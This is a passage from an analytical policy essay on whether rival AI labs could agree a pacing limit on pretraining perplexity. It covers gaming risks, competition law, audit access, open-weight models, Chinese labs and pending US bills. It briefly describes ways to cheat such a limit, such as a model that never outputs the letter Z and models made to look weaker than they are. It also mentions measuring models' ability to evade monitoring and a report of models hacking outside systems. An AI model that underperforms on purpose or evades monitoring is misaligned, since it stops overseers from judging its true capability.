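Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily cheat. A limit would give a lab a reason to make its model look weak, whereas labs want their models to look capable on ordinary benchmarks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example from the AI Futures Project, in which a lab builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite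 and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

It would also be hard to tell whether some changes were cheating. A lab might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text in an unusual way. Either change could worsen the model's score without making the model weaker. Someone would have to decide whether this broke the rules, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who.

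Kaplan therefore wants to track pretraining loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's role in building new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as performance.

Effects such as AI speeding up a lab's own research are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate that speedup at the company, and the public saw little of the evidence. Labs may have to choose between a precise number that misses much of the danger and a more relevant one that depends on expert judgement.

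According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. If so, a limit on computing power set at that level would have missed most of them.

### Whether each lab prefers the limit that suits it

Labs can agree that AI is dangerous and still prefer rules that slow their rivals more than themselves. The uncorrected version of OpenAI's measure would have slowed Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic wants the law to require evaluators and waiting periods, which it has already introduced in some form.

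But both companies have also proposed measures that could restrict themselves. OpenAI's pretraining is improving unusually quickly, so a limit on pretraining might soon affect OpenAI. Anthropic wants to track how much AI speeds up research, and METR found that this speedup was growing at Anthropic. Kaplan's technical objections also have some basis, since Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses progress made after pretraining.

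Self-interest would be easier to detect once somebody proposed a numerical limit. A lab that knows the score of its own unreleased model could suggest a limit just above that score, so that its competitors would have to stop first. OpenAI's published figures include one unreleased internal model. An independent body with access to every lab's results could choose a limit without a model of its own to protect.

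Larsen and colleagues think an imperfect limit would still be worth adopting. Labs could improve it as they discovered loopholes, and a shared standard for pretraining could later cover other kinds of progress. Their biggest reservation is that labs would keep inventing better training methods that the limit barred them from using. Those unused methods could be stolen, and they could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended or one lab broke it.

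For example, suppose a limit delays the next advance by six months, and labs then recover four of those months by using methods they had stored up. Society would still have gained two months, along with the time before the catch-up began. But progress would be faster during the catch-up, so people would have less time to react to each new model. Larsen and colleagues accept this tradeoff because almost every way of slowing AI lets some unused progress build up. Waiting periods, for instance, leave labs with finished models they have not yet used.

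The argument over perplexity produced one exchange that the labs could build on. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores. Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan released Anthropic's curve and said he was "responding in kind".

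This partly answers Zarkesh's criticism that Anthropic was too dismissive of OpenAI's gesture. It is also a small example of conditional cooperation, since one lab disclosed something valuable with no guarantee that another would follow, and another did. Concern about AI seems to have helped, though both companies also had reputations to protect. A lab gives up much less by sharing old scores than by stopping a training run, so this shows only that the labs can begin to build trust.

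### Permission to cooperate

Even two labs that trusted each other might not be allowed to agree on a limit. American competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to produce less or delay products, because customers can end up with fewer choices and higher prices. A promise not to train better models could look like such an agreement.

Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust law if they coordinate on safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A court might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently than a ban on price competition, but executives who agreed to such a standard would be taking a legal risk as well as a commercial one.

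Amodei acknowledges the problem, writing that some of the most useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Companies take less legal risk when they discuss testing methods, because doing so need not restrict what anyone sells. The White House accord encourages them to develop standards together, but a president's encouragement does not by itself exempt them from competition law. Congress could pass an exemption that specifies which agreements it covers.

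Labs could also adopt the same limit separately, without promising one another anything. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea in roughly this way, as a measure that labs could use "individually". This might reduce the legal risk, but it would also give each lab less assurance, because its rivals could change their policies without breaking a promise to it. The law can therefore push labs towards limits that are easier to abandon.

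### Checking what rivals have done

Someone has to measure perplexity for a limit on it to work. OpenAI calculated its published scores on private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create the same test texts for every lab.

To catch a lab that made its model look weaker than it was, auditors might have to read its training code and data, then train the model further to reveal abilities the lab had hidden. They would also have to check that the lab was not training another model elsewhere. This requires more access than a short visit or a few approved interviews would allow.

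Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators different access, so Anthropic might learn that OpenAI had passed an audit without knowing whether the auditors saw everything that mattered. Common rules for access would help more than another statement of shared concern, because each lab would know what another lab's successful audit meant.

Trust between the companies was already fragile when they signed the accord. Basu notes that on the day they signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI might have changed since then, but a competitor would reasonably want proof that it had.

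### Developers who publish their models

Companies that publish model weights are in some ways easier to check. If a developer releases a model as it was after pretraining, anyone can download it and measure its perplexity on any text. But the developer can't take the model back once it is released, and other people can use reinforcement learning to make it more capable. A limit on pretraining would not prevent this.

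Meta shows how sincere concern can be a reason to reject a common limit. Its chief scientist for AI signed the July statement on pacing, and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord. But Zuckerberg also defends publishing weights as a way to stop a few institutions from gaining too much power. He might therefore see a separate danger in an agreement that only a handful of labs could join and that kept the best models inside them.

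A limit could allow for open release by setting a lower threshold for models whose weights anyone can download. Meta would then have to accept a stricter rule than Anthropic or OpenAI, and those companies would have an obvious commercial interest in asking for it. An outside body would have a better chance than these competitors of persuading Meta that the difference was necessary.

### Newcomers and investors

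A common limit lets slower companies catch up, because the leaders stop at the limit while everyone else can keep improving until they reach it. If five labs were at the frontier when the limit began and ten when it ended, an agreement to hold back at the next limit would need twice as many participants. If each lab were independently 90% likely to cooperate, the chance of all of them cooperating would fall from 59% to 35%.

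New companies can also start with knowledge developed at the leading labs. Employees move between firms, and today's leading labs include two whose founders had left or broken with an earlier one. A researcher who learned a better training method while working under the limit could take that experience to a startup that had never agreed to it. The current leaders' shared values don't bind new companies, but a law can apply to them from their first day.

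Investors should object less to a limit that rivals share than to one their company adopts alone, because no rival gains while their company waits. But they still lose if revenue arrives later than they expected. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices probably expect rapid growth.

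The rise in Anthropic's shares after it delayed a training run suggests that investor pressure does not make restraint impossible. But that delay lasted only six weeks, and a limit could last until researchers solved a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Investors might be less patient with a company that had to borrow or raise money in the meantime.

### Chinese labs

The accord's signatories are all American companies, and the three Chinese developers that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so by November 2025. Chinese labs may have other precautions, but American competitors can't easily use undisclosed precautions as a reason to slow down.

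Amodei puts the American lead over China in AI at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American labs stopped completely and Chinese labs kept their present pace, Chinese labs would catch up in that time. If American labs instead halved their speed, the lead would last twice as long, but AI would be only six to twelve months behind its original schedule when Chinese labs caught up.

American labs could therefore gain at most six to twelve months without losing their lead. That is less than the extra "year or two" Amodei hopes for, unless the lead is at its longest. They could gain more only if they fell behind or Chinese labs slowed down too. This calculation assumes that Chinese labs advance at the same speed whatever American labs do. If Chinese labs depend partly on copying American models, they might slow down when American labs do, and the lead would give American labs more time.

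Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three export-related bills and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Limits on chips could slow Chinese developers without their consent. They could also make China more likely to doubt that a joint limit is about safety, since American companies would profit from the chip limits.

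The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming an international crisis, but neither government could use it to check whether the other's labs had crossed a limit.

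### What only governments can add

Shared concern has already supplied some of what an agreement needs. Executives at rival companies have said they want limits, OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged valuable data, and both have given evaluators access. Hassabis said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. None of this required a law, and lawmakers would find it much harder to write a sensible limit without the labs' expertise.

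A government can protect willing labs from competition lawsuits, require the same access for auditors everywhere, and punish a company that breaks the rules, none of which the labs can do for themselves. It can also apply the limit to companies that never wanted one. An unwilling lab that expects a large penalty may hold back as reliably as a conscientious one.

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough. He wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think the threat of lawsuits alone would not make AI companies careful enough.

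By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what the labs have been debating, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside companies.

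Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the labs would have to rely on their own agreement until then. If OpenAI's scores keep falling at METR's estimated rate, its models will reach the range that worries Pachocki well before the measures start.

OpenAI and Anthropic could test that agreement on a small scale. Each could state the result at which it would stop a training run if the other did the same, and METR, which has staff working with both companies, could check the results. Two labs would be easier to coordinate than ten, and each would learn whether the other kept its word when stopping was expensive. They would probably still want the government to assure them that the arrangement was legal before signing.
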